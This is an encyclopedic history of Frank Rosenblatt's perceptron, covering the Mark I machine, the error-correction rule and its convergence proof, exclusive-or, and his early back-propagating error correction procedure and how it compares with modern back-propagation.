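# Rosenblatt's multi-layer perceptron and the history of back-propagation

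## The perceptron and the problem of hidden units

A multi-layer perceptron is an artificial neural network in which signals pass from a set of input units, through one or more layers of intermediate units, to a set of output units. Each unit is a much simplified model of a nerve cell. It multiplies each incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the sum. The network learns by changing its weights. Nearly all neural networks in use today, including language models, learn by back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error.

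Frank Rosenblatt (1928–1971), an American psychologist, named the perceptron and first described it in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. His networks already had intermediate units, and he had a training rule with a proof, but the rule worked only on the connections into the output units. He found only a partial method for training the earlier connections. In 1986, a group around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published the account of back-propagation that won over neural-network researchers. People in other fields had already found the same mathematics. Why it all took so long and who deserves the credit are still disputed.

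### A model of the brain

Rosenblatt wanted to explain the brain. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), his long summary of his perceptron research, he wrote that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". Asked about the perceptron in 1960, he described his subject as networks "which include biological nervous systems as a subclass". Dobson and Mosteirin reprint that answer in *perceptron* (2025), a book of poems and documents about him.

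Much of the brain modelling of the time started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 had treated the nerve cell as an on-off logic element. They showed that a network of such elements can carry out any operation that one can define exactly in a finite number of words. Later theorists picked a task, such as recognising a shape at any size, and designed a circuit for it wire by wire. Rosenblatt thought people were no longer learning much about biology this way. Some of the circuits would fail if a single wire was misplaced, and nobody could trace real nerve tissue finely enough to check them. So he fixed only the statistics of the wiring, such as how many connections each cell receives, drew the rest from random numbers, and asked what such a network could learn.

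In *The Perceptron*, an article for psychologists, Rosenblatt (1958) took what he called the "connectionist" position, that an organism's memories are held in the connections between its cells as preferences for one response over another, rather than as stored pictures. "Connectionism" has since become the name for the whole approach of explaining or building intelligence with networks of simple units that learn by changing their connections.

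Symbolic AI, the rival approach, was taking shape in the same years. It treats thinking in general as applying explicit rules to strings of symbols. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were writing programs that solved problems this way, such as finding proofs in logic. The two camps later fought hard, but there is little sign of that conflict in Rosenblatt's book. He thought many of Newell, Shaw and Simon's results would probably carry over to a perceptron that could follow a program of steps. He also recommended a survey by Marvin Minsky, who soon became his best-known critic, as an entertaining statement from "the loyal opposition".

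The public heard a more sensational account. The Office of Naval Research funded the work, and in July 1958 the *New York Times* ran a story headed "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". KubeDojo's online history, *The Perceptron*, dates the story to 8 July. Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and quoted a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, that read "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". He blamed the coverage for part of other scientists' hostility towards him.

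That same summer, in his laboratory's magazine *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that would recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The uses he described included reading handwriting, obeying spoken commands, translating speech and serving as a robot observer on space missions. He warned that practical uses were not close, but a reporter could have drawn most of the newspapers' claims from that article alone. Rosenblatt was far more careful in his *Psychological Review* article of the same year, where he placed the perceptron's limit at relations between things. A request such as "Name the object left of the square" was generally too hard for it.

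### Three kinds of unit

The building block is the threshold unit. It has inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each either 0 or 1, and a weight for each input. Its output is 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … > θ

and 0 otherwise, where θ is a set number, the threshold. An input with a positive weight is excitatory, because a signal there pushes the sum up towards the threshold. An input with a negative weight is inhibitory.

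Rosenblatt sorted his units by their place in the network. Sensory units, or S-units, respond to the outside world, usually to light. Association units, or A-units, take their inputs from S-units. Response units, or R-units, take their inputs from A-units, and their outputs are the network's answer. In the basic model, the weights from S-units to A-units are fixed, and learning changes only the weights from A-units to R-units.

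The laboratory built this as an electrical machine, the Mark I, with 400 S-units, 512 A-units and 8 R-units. Hay, Lynch and Smith (1960) describe it in detail in *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual*. The S-units were light-sensitive resistors in a 20 by 20 grid, mounted where the film would go in a camera. When enough light fell on one, a relay closed and put out 24 volts, positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. Each A-unit added the voltages that reached it and switched on if the total passed a threshold, which was the same for all A-units.

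Each A-unit that was on sent its own voltage, between −11 and +11 volts, to an R-unit. A small electric motor set that voltage by turning a potentiometer, which works like a volume knob, at about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute at full power. The positions of the 512 potentiometers were the machine's entire memory.

The wiring between S-units and A-units ran across large plugboards. To avoid imposing their own preferences, the builders had an IBM 704 generate the connections pseudo-randomly and print them, one page per A-unit. With all 512 A-units in use, each could have at most 15 excitatory and 15 inhibitory connections. An operator could rewire the boards, but Hay and colleagues advise against doing it often because it was slow and costly and wore out the sockets. Each A-unit therefore responded to the same small, scattered set of points throughout any experiment, and usually well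 beyond it.

### Learning from mistakes

The training procedure that worked best was error correction. The operator shows a picture and looks at the R-unit. If its output is right, nothing changes. If the output is wrong, the weight from every active A-unit to that R-unit moves by the same small amount, upwards if the R-unit should have been on and downwards if it should have been off. Weights from inactive A-units stay as they are. In symbols,

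change in wᵢ = η (t − y) xᵢ

where t is the output the operator wants, y the output obtained, xᵢ the signal from A-unit i, and η the size of the step.

On the Mark I, an operator did part of this by hand. The operator put the machine in its "respond" state, noted which R-units were wrong, and flipped the switch beside each one. Current then flowed back to the motors of the active A-units. Every few seconds the operator reset the machine and let it respond again, returning each switch to neutral once its R-unit was right.

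The rule is easy to run by hand on a small problem, such as the function AND, where the output should be 1 only if both inputs are 1. Rosenblatt's basic R-unit had its threshold at zero, and such a unit cannot compute AND from two inputs alone. To stay off when either input is on by itself, it needs both weights at zero or below, but then it also stays off when both inputs are on. Adding a third input that is always 1 solves this, because its weight, w₀, acts as an adjustable threshold.

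All three weights start at 0, the step is 1, and the cases repeat in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). The unit outputs 1 if w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The table lists only the cases the unit gets wrong, since the weights don't change on the others.

| Pass | Inputs | Sum | Output should be | New w₀, w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
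| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −1, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | −1 | 1 | −1, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1, 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | −2, 2, 1 |

With weights −2, 2 and 1, the four sums are −2, −1, 0 and 1. Only the last is above zero, so the unit now computes AND, and no further corrections occur.

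Rosenblatt's main theorem is that if some set of A-to-R weights gives the right answer for every picture, error correction will find such a set after a finite number of corrections, even though the weights move erratically along the way. This holds for any starting weights and any order of pictures, as long as each picture keeps coming back.

Rosenblatt's proof went through several repairs. He admits in a footnote that the first published version was not rigorous, and he credits colleagues with much of the final one. In the same footnote, he dismisses a shorter proof by Seymour Papert, later Minsky's co-author, saying it contains several logical errors. According to KubeDojo, Albert Novikoff published a tighter proof in 1962. The argument textbooks now give is short enough to sketch here.

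Write the weights as a vector w and the inputs, including the constant one, as a vector x. For every case where the output should be 0, reverse the sign of x, so that a right answer always means that w·x is positive. Suppose a solution w* exists, and that w*·x is at least some positive number δ in every case. Start from w = 0. Each correction adds the current x to w, which has two effects:

- The product w·w* grows by at least δ, so after n corrections it is at least nδ.
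- The squared length of w grows by 2w·x + |x|². Since the unit has just made an error, w·x is zero or negative, so the growth is at most R², where R is the length of the longest x. After n corrections the length of w is at most R√n.

The dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so nδ ≤ R√n |w*|, and therefore n ≤ R²|w*|²/δ². In other words, the corrections must end because w would otherwise grow in the direction of the solution faster than it can grow in length. For AND, the solution (−3, 2, 2) has δ = 1 and squared length 17, and R² is 3, so there can be at most 51 corrections. The run above took 10. Rosenblatt says that his own bounds are also generally poor estimates of the actual number of steps.

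The theorem covers the search for A-to-R weights only when the A-units are ones for which suitable weights exist. It does not show how to get such A-units. Rosenblatt also proved that when there are more pictures than A-units, at least one way of sorting the pictures into two classes has no solution. As the number of pictures grows, the chance that a randomly chosen sorting has a solution falls towards zero.

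### Exclusive-or

The smallest example of a missing solution is exclusive-or, the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single threshold unit connected directly to the inputs would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0, 0 should give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1, 0 should give 1, so w₁ > θ.
- Inputs 0, 1 should give 1, so w₂ > θ.
- Inputs 1, 1 should give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

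Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so error correction would keep changing them forever.

Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit divides the plane along a straight line, with output 1 on one side and 0 on the other. For AND, a line can separate the corner (1,1) from the other three. For exclusive-or, the two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Two classes of points are linearly separable if a line can divide them, or, with more inputs, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart. A single threshold unit can compute exactly the functions that are linearly separable in its inputs. Minsky and Papert later proved much broader limits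 of this kind.

Two intermediate units remove the difficulty. The first, h₁, adds the two inputs and switches on if the sum is above 0.5. The second, h₂, adds the same inputs and switches on only if the sum is above 1.5. The output unit gives h₁ a weight of 1 and h₂ a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
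| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So h₁ is on when at least one input is on, and h₂ is on when both are. Each unit signals a property of the input, called a feature. The problem is not linearly separable in the raw inputs, but it is in these two features, so error correction could find the output weights by itself. The units h₁ and h₂ are called hidden units because they stand between input and output, and the examples give correct values only for the output. Rosenblatt's A-units are hidden units in this sense. Here, someone who already knew how to break exclusive-or into simpler features supplied the hidden units' values.

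Rosenblatt understood all this. His first theorem is that a perceptron with A-units can, in principle, represent any classification of on-off pictures. The proof gives every possible picture its own A-unit, with a weight of +1 from each point that is lit in that picture, −1 from each dark point, and a threshold that only this picture reaches. The R-unit then needs just one weight of the right sign per picture. He leaves it to the reader to show that S-units wired directly to an R-unit cannot represent every classification. He calls the construction uneconomical. For a 20 by 20 grid of on-off points, it would need 2⁴⁰⁰ A-units, a number with more than 120 digits, while the Mark I had 512.

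Writers count a perceptron's layers in different ways, which causes a lot of confusion. Rosenblatt counted layers of units, including the inputs, so for him the Mark I was a three-layer perceptron. Later writers often count layers of trainable connections, and by that count it was "single-layer". The exclusive-or network above has three layers of units and two layers of connections.

### Reading letters

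Rosenblatt reports experiments with letters of the alphabet that John Hay, a member of his group, ran on the Mark I. In one, the machine learned to tell apart eight large block letters, which could appear at random places over a considerable part of the grid. In another, it learned all 26 letters, each always in the same position, and five R-units gave the answer as a five-digit binary code. This task was about the most that the Mark I could manage, in Rosenblatt's judgment, and a bad assignment of codes to letters could make it too hard for the machine. When the group tried two typefaces together, the best score was about 85%. At that level of difficulty, moving a letter from where the machine had learned it was likely to make the response wrong.

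The Mark I was nothing special as a reading machine, even then. George Nagy, who took his doctorate under Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1962, points out in his talk *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011) that commercial machines for reading print had been on sale for several years. The Mark I was new, he says, in that it learned its letters "by being zapped when it made a mistake".

The machine recognized the eight letters in shifting positions without having learned their shapes. Each picture switches on a set of A-units, and training on that picture changes the weights of that set. The training helps with a new picture only to the extent that the new picture switches on the same A-units. With random wiring, the overlap between two sets depends on how many lit points the two pictures share. An "E" moved over by one point shares many points with the original and usually gets the same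 answer, while an "E" in the opposite corner shares none. The machine could handle moving letters because its training had included each letter in many places, so a letter in a new place mostly lit points that the same letter had lit before.

In *Research Trends* Rosenblatt uses his theory to predict how well this kind of learning should work. He considers a perceptron with 100 A-units for each of two responses, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles in random positions. It should correctly name a square or circle from the training set with probability 0.92, and a new one with probability 0.85. With unlimited training, both probabilities converge on 0.887. He presented this as proof that the machine could generalise, and in a sense it is, but the new squares appear in positions among those of the training squares.

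*Principles of Neurodynamics* describes the stricter test, in which the network learns to tell squares from circles in one part of the grid and then has to do so in another part, where the shapes touch none of the earlier points. If the shapes are equal in area and have had equal training, nothing carries over, because a square in the new position inherits equal and opposite tendencies from the old squares and the old circles. Rosenblatt, to his credit, emphasized this result. He writes that a perceptron of this type can tell a circle from a triangle in the lower half of its field only if it has already been shown circles and triangles there. In his *Psychological Review* article four years earlier, he had conceded that such a system groups pictures by the areas where they overlap, not by their outlines.

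More training of the R-units would not fix this. The 512 A-units were what researchers now call random features, hidden units whose incoming weights are set at random and never trained. A random feature of a picture is something like "enough of these twenty scattered points are lit". Features such as an edge or a corner would have worked far better. Rosenblatt had already noted in 1958 that performance improves if the connections into the A-units are arranged to make them sensitive to contours. An engineer could build in such an arrangement by hand, but a brain model should be able to learn it. In 1962 he wrote that he expected a considerable gain if the connections from S-units to A-units could be trained too.

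The obstacle shows up even in the exclusive-or network. Suppose the weights are not yet right, and the network outputs 0 for the inputs 1, 0 when it should output 1. Hidden unit h₁ may have failed to switch on, h₂ may have switched on when it should have stayed off, or both may be correct and the output weights wrong. The example gives only the correct output, which isn't enough to determine which weights to change. Working out how much each hidden unit or connection contributed to an error at the output is called the problem of credit assignment. With 512 hidden units and up to thirty connections into each, there are far too many possibilities to try one by one.

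Rosenblatt defines the error of an R-unit as the difference between the response the trainer wants and the response obtained. He cannot define an A-unit's error this way because "the desired state of the A-unit is unknown", except that it should help the network reach the right answer. He considered going through the possible states of all the A-units, testing each for a solution, and then using ordinary error correction to teach the A-units a state that passed. He rejected this as evading the real issue, since the trainer would have to know the solution beforehand, and looked for a rule that didn't require that knowledge.

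## Rosenblatt's multi-layer perceptrons, 1960 to 1962

Rosenblatt gave his rule for the earlier connections in chapter 13 of *Principles of Neurodynamics*, which his laboratory had already circulated as a report in March 1961. In chapter 12, he rejected the crudest method, which treats every unit as wrong whenever the network's answer is wrong. This method can fail because it doesn't give each unit its own error. R-units in this part of the book output +1 or −1, depending on the sign of their sum. Suppose one active A-unit feeds two R-units through equal positive weights, and one R-unit should be positive and the other negative. Both come out positive. Correcting both makes both negative, correcting both again makes them positive, and this repeats forever.

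### The local information rule

A positive error would mean that an A-unit should switch on for the current picture, and a negative error would mean that it should switch off. Rosenblatt decided that any procedure for setting these errors should obey what he called the local information rule, which excludes any trainer who inspects the whole network. Under this rule, an A-unit's error may depend only on the signals it receives, its own activity, the weights of its outgoing connections, and the errors of the units those connections lead to.

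His first theorem in the chapter is that some problems have a solution that no deterministic procedure can be sure of finding while obeying the local information rule. A procedure is deterministic here if it always makes the same correction in the same state, and makes identical corrections to two parts of the network that are in identical states.

The proof is a small example. Two S-units each connect to two A-units, and each A-unit connects to two R-units. Picture 1 lights only the first S-unit, and the R-units should output +1 and −1. Picture 2 lights only the second S-unit, and they should output −1 and +1. In one solution, each A-unit responds to a different picture. But suppose all the weights start equal. The two A-units then receive the same signal, so they are both on or both off, and they pass it on through equal weights. Under the local information rule, a procedure has no information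 that distinguishes them, so they get the same error and the same correction, and stay identical. The pair therefore acts as a single hidden unit, which cannot push the same R-unit up for one picture and down for the other.

Unequal starting weights would avoid the problem in this example. But Rosenblatt's guarantee for the A-to-R weights had held from any starting point, and he wanted a guarantee here that did too, so he added randomness to the procedure itself.

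### Back-propagating error correction

Rosenblatt called the result the back-propagating error correction procedure, because it starts from the errors of the R-units and passes corrections back towards the S-units if a quick correction at the output fails. For each picture, it runs as follows:

1. Work out the error of every R-unit.
2. Set the error of every A-unit to 0. Then go through its connections to R-units that are in error, and for each one add −1 or +1 with the probability shown in the table.
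3. For every unit whose error is not 0, change the weights of its active incoming connections by one fixed step, upwards if the error is positive and downwards if it is negative.

| A-unit is | Its weight to the R-unit, compared with that R-unit's error | Add | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | opposite sign | −1 | p₁ |
| off | same sign | +1 | p₂ |
| off | opposite sign, or weight is zero | +1 | p₃ |

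p₁ governs switching off A-units that add to an error, and p₂ governs switching on A-units whose signal would reduce it. The last case, governed by a small p₃, switches on A-units that would have no effect on the error or increase it. Rosenblatt included this case because otherwise a network could get stuck with no A-unit responding and every weight of the wrong sign. An A-unit needed for some picture could also stop responding permanently because its weight had the wrong sign for a while.

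The network from the symmetry argument shows the rules at work. Let every S-to-A weight be 1 and every A-to-R weight be 3, with a step of 1, and let an A-unit switch on when its sum reaches 1. The probabilities are p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.3 and p₃ = 0.1, a combination that Rosenblatt tried. Then picture 1 appears:

- Both A-units switch on. Each R-unit receives 3 + 3 = 6 and puts out +1, which is right for R₁ and wrong for R₂. The error of R₂ is −1 − 1 = −2.
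- The two weights into R₂ drop from 3 to 2. Its sum would now be 4, which is still positive, so the error passes back.
- Both A-units are on and have positive weights to R₂, whose error is negative. Each gets −1 with probability 0.9. The chance that both do is 0.81, that only one does is 0.18, and that neither does is 0.01.
- Suppose only A₁ does. The weight from the lit S-unit to A₁ drops from 1 to 0. Weights from the dark S-unit stay as they are.

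The next time picture 1 appears, only A₂ switches on, so chance has broken the symmetry between the two A-units. R₁ receives 3 and responds correctly. R₂ receives 2 and responds incorrectly, and it is still wrong after its weight drops to 1. The error passes back again, and with probability 0.9 the procedure switches off A₂ too, although R₁'s correct response depends on it. If that happens, neither A-unit responds to picture 1 until a change made with probability p₂ or p₃ switches one back on.

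Rosenblatt's second theorem is that this random procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1 under four conditions: some set of weights solves the problem, every picture keeps coming back, the A-to-R weights stay within fixed limits, and all three probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Because the probabilities are above 0, the A-units will eventually reach a pattern of responses for which suitable A-to-R weights exist. Because they are below 1, there is always some chance that this pattern lasts long enough for ordinary error correction to find those weights. If the pattern changes too soon, the network will eventually return to it, and error correction can start again.

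This works only if the chance of success does not shrink towards zero from one try to the next. It cannot do so if the A-to-R weights are limited, because there is then a maximum number of corrections that a try could need. Rosenblatt calls the assumption plausible for unlimited weights but does not prove it.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how long this takes, and Rosenblatt says that he had no quantitative theory of such networks. This is a serious gap, because a guarantee of eventual success does not distinguish back-propagating error correction from blind search. Rosenblatt had just pointed out that changing every weight at random for as long as errors occur would also succeed eventually, if the weights are bounded.

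### Horizontal and vertical bars

Simulation was the only way to find out whether the procedure was useful, so Carl Kesler, a programmer on the project, ran it on a Burroughs 220 at Cornell and an IBM 704 at New York University. The task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Each bar was 4 points wide and 20 long, on a 20 by 20 grid whose opposite edges were joined, so there were 20 possible bars in each direction.

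One set of runs used 50 A-units with 10 incoming connections each. All the S-to-A weights started at 10 and the threshold was 50, so at first an A-unit switched on if five of its ten points were lit. Kesler used the same 20 networks and training sequences for every combination of the three probabilities, including all three at 0, which left the A-units fixed.

Rosenblatt reports that training the S-to-A weights could make the network unstable and slower to learn than one with fixed A-units, if the probabilities were large and the threshold was small enough. The A-units kept changing while the A-to-R weights were still approaching a solution that the old A-units would have allowed. Changing the S-to-A weights slowly worked better. In all the runs he shows, the program corrected the A-to-R weights first and passed an error back only if that failed.

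The other set of runs used just 20 A-units for the 40 bars, so that in many cases he expected no solution to exist with fixed A-units. Here the benefit of training depended on the number of incoming connections:

- With 4 connections per A-unit, training the S-to-A weights made little difference.
- With 50 connections per A-unit and fixed weights, the networks did worse than those with 4.
- With 50 connections per A-unit and probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, they overtook the networks with 4.

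Rosenblatt explained that a network with many connections can keep the useful ones and reduce the rest to zero, while a network with few connections has fewer useful ones to keep. He concluded that p₁ should generally be the largest of the three probabilities and p₃ the smallest.

By 1961, a network with trained hidden units had beaten the same network with fixed ones. The evidence is thin, consisting of averaged learning curves on one easy task, telling horizontal from vertical bars, with nothing about which features the A-units ended up detecting. Rosenblatt says later in the book that this task does not demand much of the wiring between S-units and A-units.

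He also suggested, but did not test, that trained A-units could help a network learn new tasks on the same kind of picture. A network that had already learned several tasks on line drawings, for example, should learn another faster than a network with its original random A-units, because its A-units would have adapted to line drawings.

Another experiment rewired the A-units instead of adjusting their weights. The program kept a running score for each A-unit, using three probabilities much like those above, and gave the unit new connections when the score reached a limit. This worked only slightly better than fixed wiring and took a lot of computer time. By this point, Rosenblatt had come to think it likely that no procedure obeying the local information rule could train the earlier connections efficiently.

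### How it differs from gradient descent

He was wrong about that, and back-propagation is the counterexample. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to minimise a measure of the difference between the actual and desired outputs. In back-propagation, the error of a hidden unit is

e = f′(s) × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …)

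where s is the unit's weighted sum, f′(s) is the slope of its output at that sum, w₁, w₂ and so on are its outgoing weights, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the errors of the units they lead to. The local information rule allows every term on the right-hand side.

Both procedures send errors backwards through the outgoing weights, and for p₁ and p₂ they push a hidden unit in the same direction if only one R-unit is in error. But back-propagating error correction is not gradient descent:

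- It has no overall measure of error that its steps are designed to reduce.
- It uses only the signs of the output errors and the outgoing weights, so a weight of 0.1 counts for as much as a weight of 10.
- Chance decides whether a hidden unit gets an error, and the change to each weight then has a fixed size.
- Under p₃, it sometimes pushes a hidden unit in the direction that makes the output worse.

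The formula would have been useless for Rosenblatt's A-units anyway, because gradient descent needs units whose output changes smoothly. A threshold unit's output is flat on both sides of its jump, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Every hidden unit would therefore get an error of zero.

In chapter 10, Rosenblatt analysed R-units whose output rises continuously with their sum. He proved that error correction can bring their outputs as close as desired to any set of target outputs for which suitable A-to-R weights exist. His colleague R. D. Joseph suggested the proof, which tracks a non-negative quantity that falls with each correction. But the proof assumes that the A-units are threshold units with fixed inputs. When Rosenblatt allowed more general continuous functions between the A-units and the R-unit, he found that systematic correction fails in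 some cases, and he used random changes to the weights instead. He never calculated how a small change in an S-to-A weight would alter the final error, which would have given him the gradient if the A-units as well as the R-units had been smooth.

Rosenblatt's symmetry theorem, however, applies fully to back-propagation. Two hidden units with identical weights get identical corrections, so they stay identical. Geoffrey Hinton at first raised this as an objection to the method, but small random starting weights are enough to prevent the problem.

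### What extra layers are for

In chapter 14, Rosenblatt takes stock of perceptrons with three layers of units, S, A and R. He lists five deficiencies:

1. The network may have to be excessively large.
2. Learning may take too long.
3. The network may depend too much on someone outside it to evaluate its answers.
4. It does not generalise well enough.
5. It cannot separate the essential parts of a complex scene well enough.

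Rosenblatt attributed the excessive size mainly to the failure to separate the parts of an input. His example was adding up a million digits. A three-layer perceptron would need to represent all 10¹·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, whereas a system that processes one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 10⁸ states. He attributed the slow learning mainly to poor generalisation, since a network that generalised well would need only a few examples of each class.

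Rosenblatt did not expect additional layers to produce any new kind of response, since three layers are enough for any classification if there are enough A-units. The only possible gain from a deeper network was efficiency, and he thought the most striking improvement would be in generalisation.

Adding layers would not by itself make a network generalise. Joseph had analysed networks with many layers of randomly wired A-units, all of whose connections were inhibitory. If he chose the number of connections well, different pictures came to activate statistically independent sets of units as he added layers. This made all discriminations equally easy, but two nearly identical pictures became no more closely related than two with nothing in common, so the network could not generalise from a picture to a similar one.

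The extra layer therefore needed some structure, and in chapter 15 Rosenblatt builds it in by hand. Each second-layer A-unit receives signals from a group of first-layer A-units that have the same pattern of connections, each at a different place on the grid. The second-layer unit switches on if any unit in its group does, much as in Kunihiko Fukushima's later networks. If each group covers every position, and each first-layer unit responds to only one picture, a response learned for one square carries over perfectly to every shifted copy.

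That would take far too many units on a grid of any size, but smaller groups also help. Rosenblatt calculated the effect for squares covering a quarter of a very large grid, with four excitatory and four inhibitory connections per first-layer unit. With five or more positions per group, a square shares more second-layer units with a shifted copy that it doesn't touch than with a random pattern of the same area. In a three-layer perceptron, it would share fewer units with the shifted copy than with the random pattern.

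### Grouping by succession in time

A brain model ought to acquire such groups by itself. Rosenblatt worked on this with his Cornell colleagues H. D. Block and Bruce Knight, and they had a first analysis by July 1960. They relied on the fact that physical objects persist and mostly move and change gradually, so one view of an object is likely to be followed by another view of the same object.

Block, Knight and Rosenblatt (1962), in *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II*, describe a network with S-units, two layers of A-units, and R-units. Each second-layer A-unit has a partner in the first layer and switches on whenever its partner does. It also receives a trainable connection from every first-layer A-unit, with a weight that starts at zero. If a first-layer unit is on at one moment and a second-layer unit is on at the next, the weight between them grows by a small amount.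 Each weight also decays at a rate proportional to its size.

Suppose a square on the left of the grid is regularly followed by a square on the right. The first-layer A-units for the left square are on just before the second-layer A-units for the right square, so the weights between these two sets grow, without any error signal. In time, the left square alone switches on the second-layer units for both squares. If an R-unit then learns a response to the left square, it strengthens its connections from both sets of second-layer units, so it gives the same response to the right square.

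After long training, the extra signal that reaches a given second-layer unit when picture i appears is

gᵢ = (η/d) × the sum over all pairs j, k of nᵢⱼ fⱼₖ aₖ

Here η is the rate of growth and d the rate of decay. The number nᵢⱼ counts the first-layer units that respond to both picture i and picture j, fⱼₖ is how often picture k comes straight after picture j, and aₖ is 1 if the second-layer unit responds to picture k and 0 if not. So the signal is large if pictures that overlap with i tend to be followed by pictures to which the unit responds. Since aₖ also depends on the extra signals, one solves the equations by starting with all the signals at zero and recalculating them repeatedly. Block and colleagues prove that the signals stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are pictures.

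Rosenblatt works through an example with three pictures and ten A-units in each layer. Picture 2 shares three first-layer units with picture 3 and only one with picture 1. But in training, pictures 1 and 2 often follow each other, and picture 3 rarely follows either. By the end, this order has outweighed the overlap in the first layer, and pictures 1 and 2 activate exactly the same second-layer units, while picture 3 remains distinct.

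The grouping also extends to pictures outside the training sequence. Suppose the training patterns all jumped from the left half of the grid to the right half. A new letter on the left overlaps some of those patterns more than others, and it activates second-layer units belonging to the shifted copies of the ones it overlaps most. The letter's own shifted copy activates many of the same units. If the network then learns a response to the letter on the left, it gives the same response when the letter appears on the right. Compact blobs make better training patterns than scattered dots, because scattered dots all overlap a new letter about equally.

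This is an advance on the three-layer perceptron, which failed a similar test with squares and circles. But clean grouping has strict conditions. Suppose the network must sort pictures into two classes so that all K members of a class activate exactly the same second-layer units. Block and colleagues show that the chance of a picture being followed by one of its own class must then be greater than K/(K + 1), which is over 95% for a class of 20. Different pictures must also overlap very little. If any two share q first-layer units, each picture must activate more than K(K − 1)q units in addition to those, or more than 380q for a class of 20. Rosenblatt notes that useful generalisation does not require conditions this strict.

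The analysis also approximates many small separate changes as a smooth flow. In *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*, Kesten (1963) studied convergence again, using a random sequence of pictures in which the probability of each picture depends only on the one before. He also replaced the threshold unit's sudden jump with a function of limited steepness.

A bigger limitation is that this rule groups stimuli that occur close together in time. Block and colleagues note that the letter A in different positions and fonts forms one class because its versions follow one another, regardless of their shapes. This suits a world of slowly moving objects. But errors at the output never reach the A-units, so the four-layer perceptron cannot adapt its features to the distinction that the R-units have to make. Back-propagating error correction was meant to solve this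 problem.

### Feature detectors designed by hand

Meanwhile, the physiologist David Hubel had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to lines and bars at particular places and angles, and Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues had found several kinds of feature-detecting nerve cells in the frog. In chapter 23, Rosenblatt uses these results to design a layer of A-units that he calls local property detectors.

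What each unit detects depends on where its excitatory and inhibitory connections lie on the grid. A spot detector has a patch of one kind surrounded by a ring of the other. A line detector has a long, narrow patch of one kind with the other on both sides, and an edge detector has a patch of each kind side by side. The next layer of A-units then receives signals for lines and edges instead of single points of light.

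Rosenblatt uses the ends of lines to show how many units a network can save by reusing detectors. Suppose lines come at 100 different angles and can end at 100 × 100 places. A separate detector for every combination of angle and place would take a million units. Rosenblatt instead uses 10,000 detectors, one per place, that respond to a line ending there at any angle, and another 10,000 line detectors that supply the angle. A unit in the next layer can then signal a horizontal line ending at a given place by combining one detector of each kind. The same 20,000 detectors can also be combined in other ways, for example to detect moving lines.

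He then restricts each unit's retinal field, the part of the grid from which it draws its signals. Units near the S-units have small fields, and fields grow from layer to layer. One of his test problems is to tell an upright letter T from an upside-down one, where the T is 9 points wide and 10 tall and can be anywhere on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. Rosenblatt calculates the chance that a randomly wired unit in the second layer of A-units will be useful for this. Giving the unit line detectors as inputs, instead of single points, raises the chance more than a thousandfold. Limiting its field to a 20 by 20 patch raises the chance by more than five orders of magnitude and makes the task feasible for a network the size of a human brain.

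In a harder problem, the network must decide whether two Ts, which can be far apart, are the same way up. Rosenblatt used three layers of A-units for this. The first detects local features, the second detects small patterns such as a T within its own patch, and the third combines these patterns across the whole grid. A brain-sized network could then handle a 100 by 100 grid but not a 1,000 by 1,000 one. He thought people would do little better than chance on the larger grid if they saw it only in a brief flash.

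The design is a feature hierarchy, since later units respond to combinations of features that earlier units detect. Rosenblatt designed the detectors himself, partly from Hubel's recordings, and wired the later layers at random, so neither was learned. He thought this was reasonable in a brain model because most such mechanisms in animals appeared to be inherited.

### Rosenblatt's list of unsolved problems

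Rosenblatt ends the book with fifteen problems for future study. He wanted a theory of how fast error correction learns, and a way to calculate how likely it is that a given kind of perceptron can solve a given task. He asked which arrangement of feature detectors is best, and how the design of four-layer perceptrons affects their performance. Other problems concern speech recognition, separating a figure from its background, abstract concepts, and memory in real brains. The fourth problem is to find an "efficient reinforcement scheme for preterminal connections". Preterminal connections are all those that do not end on R-units.

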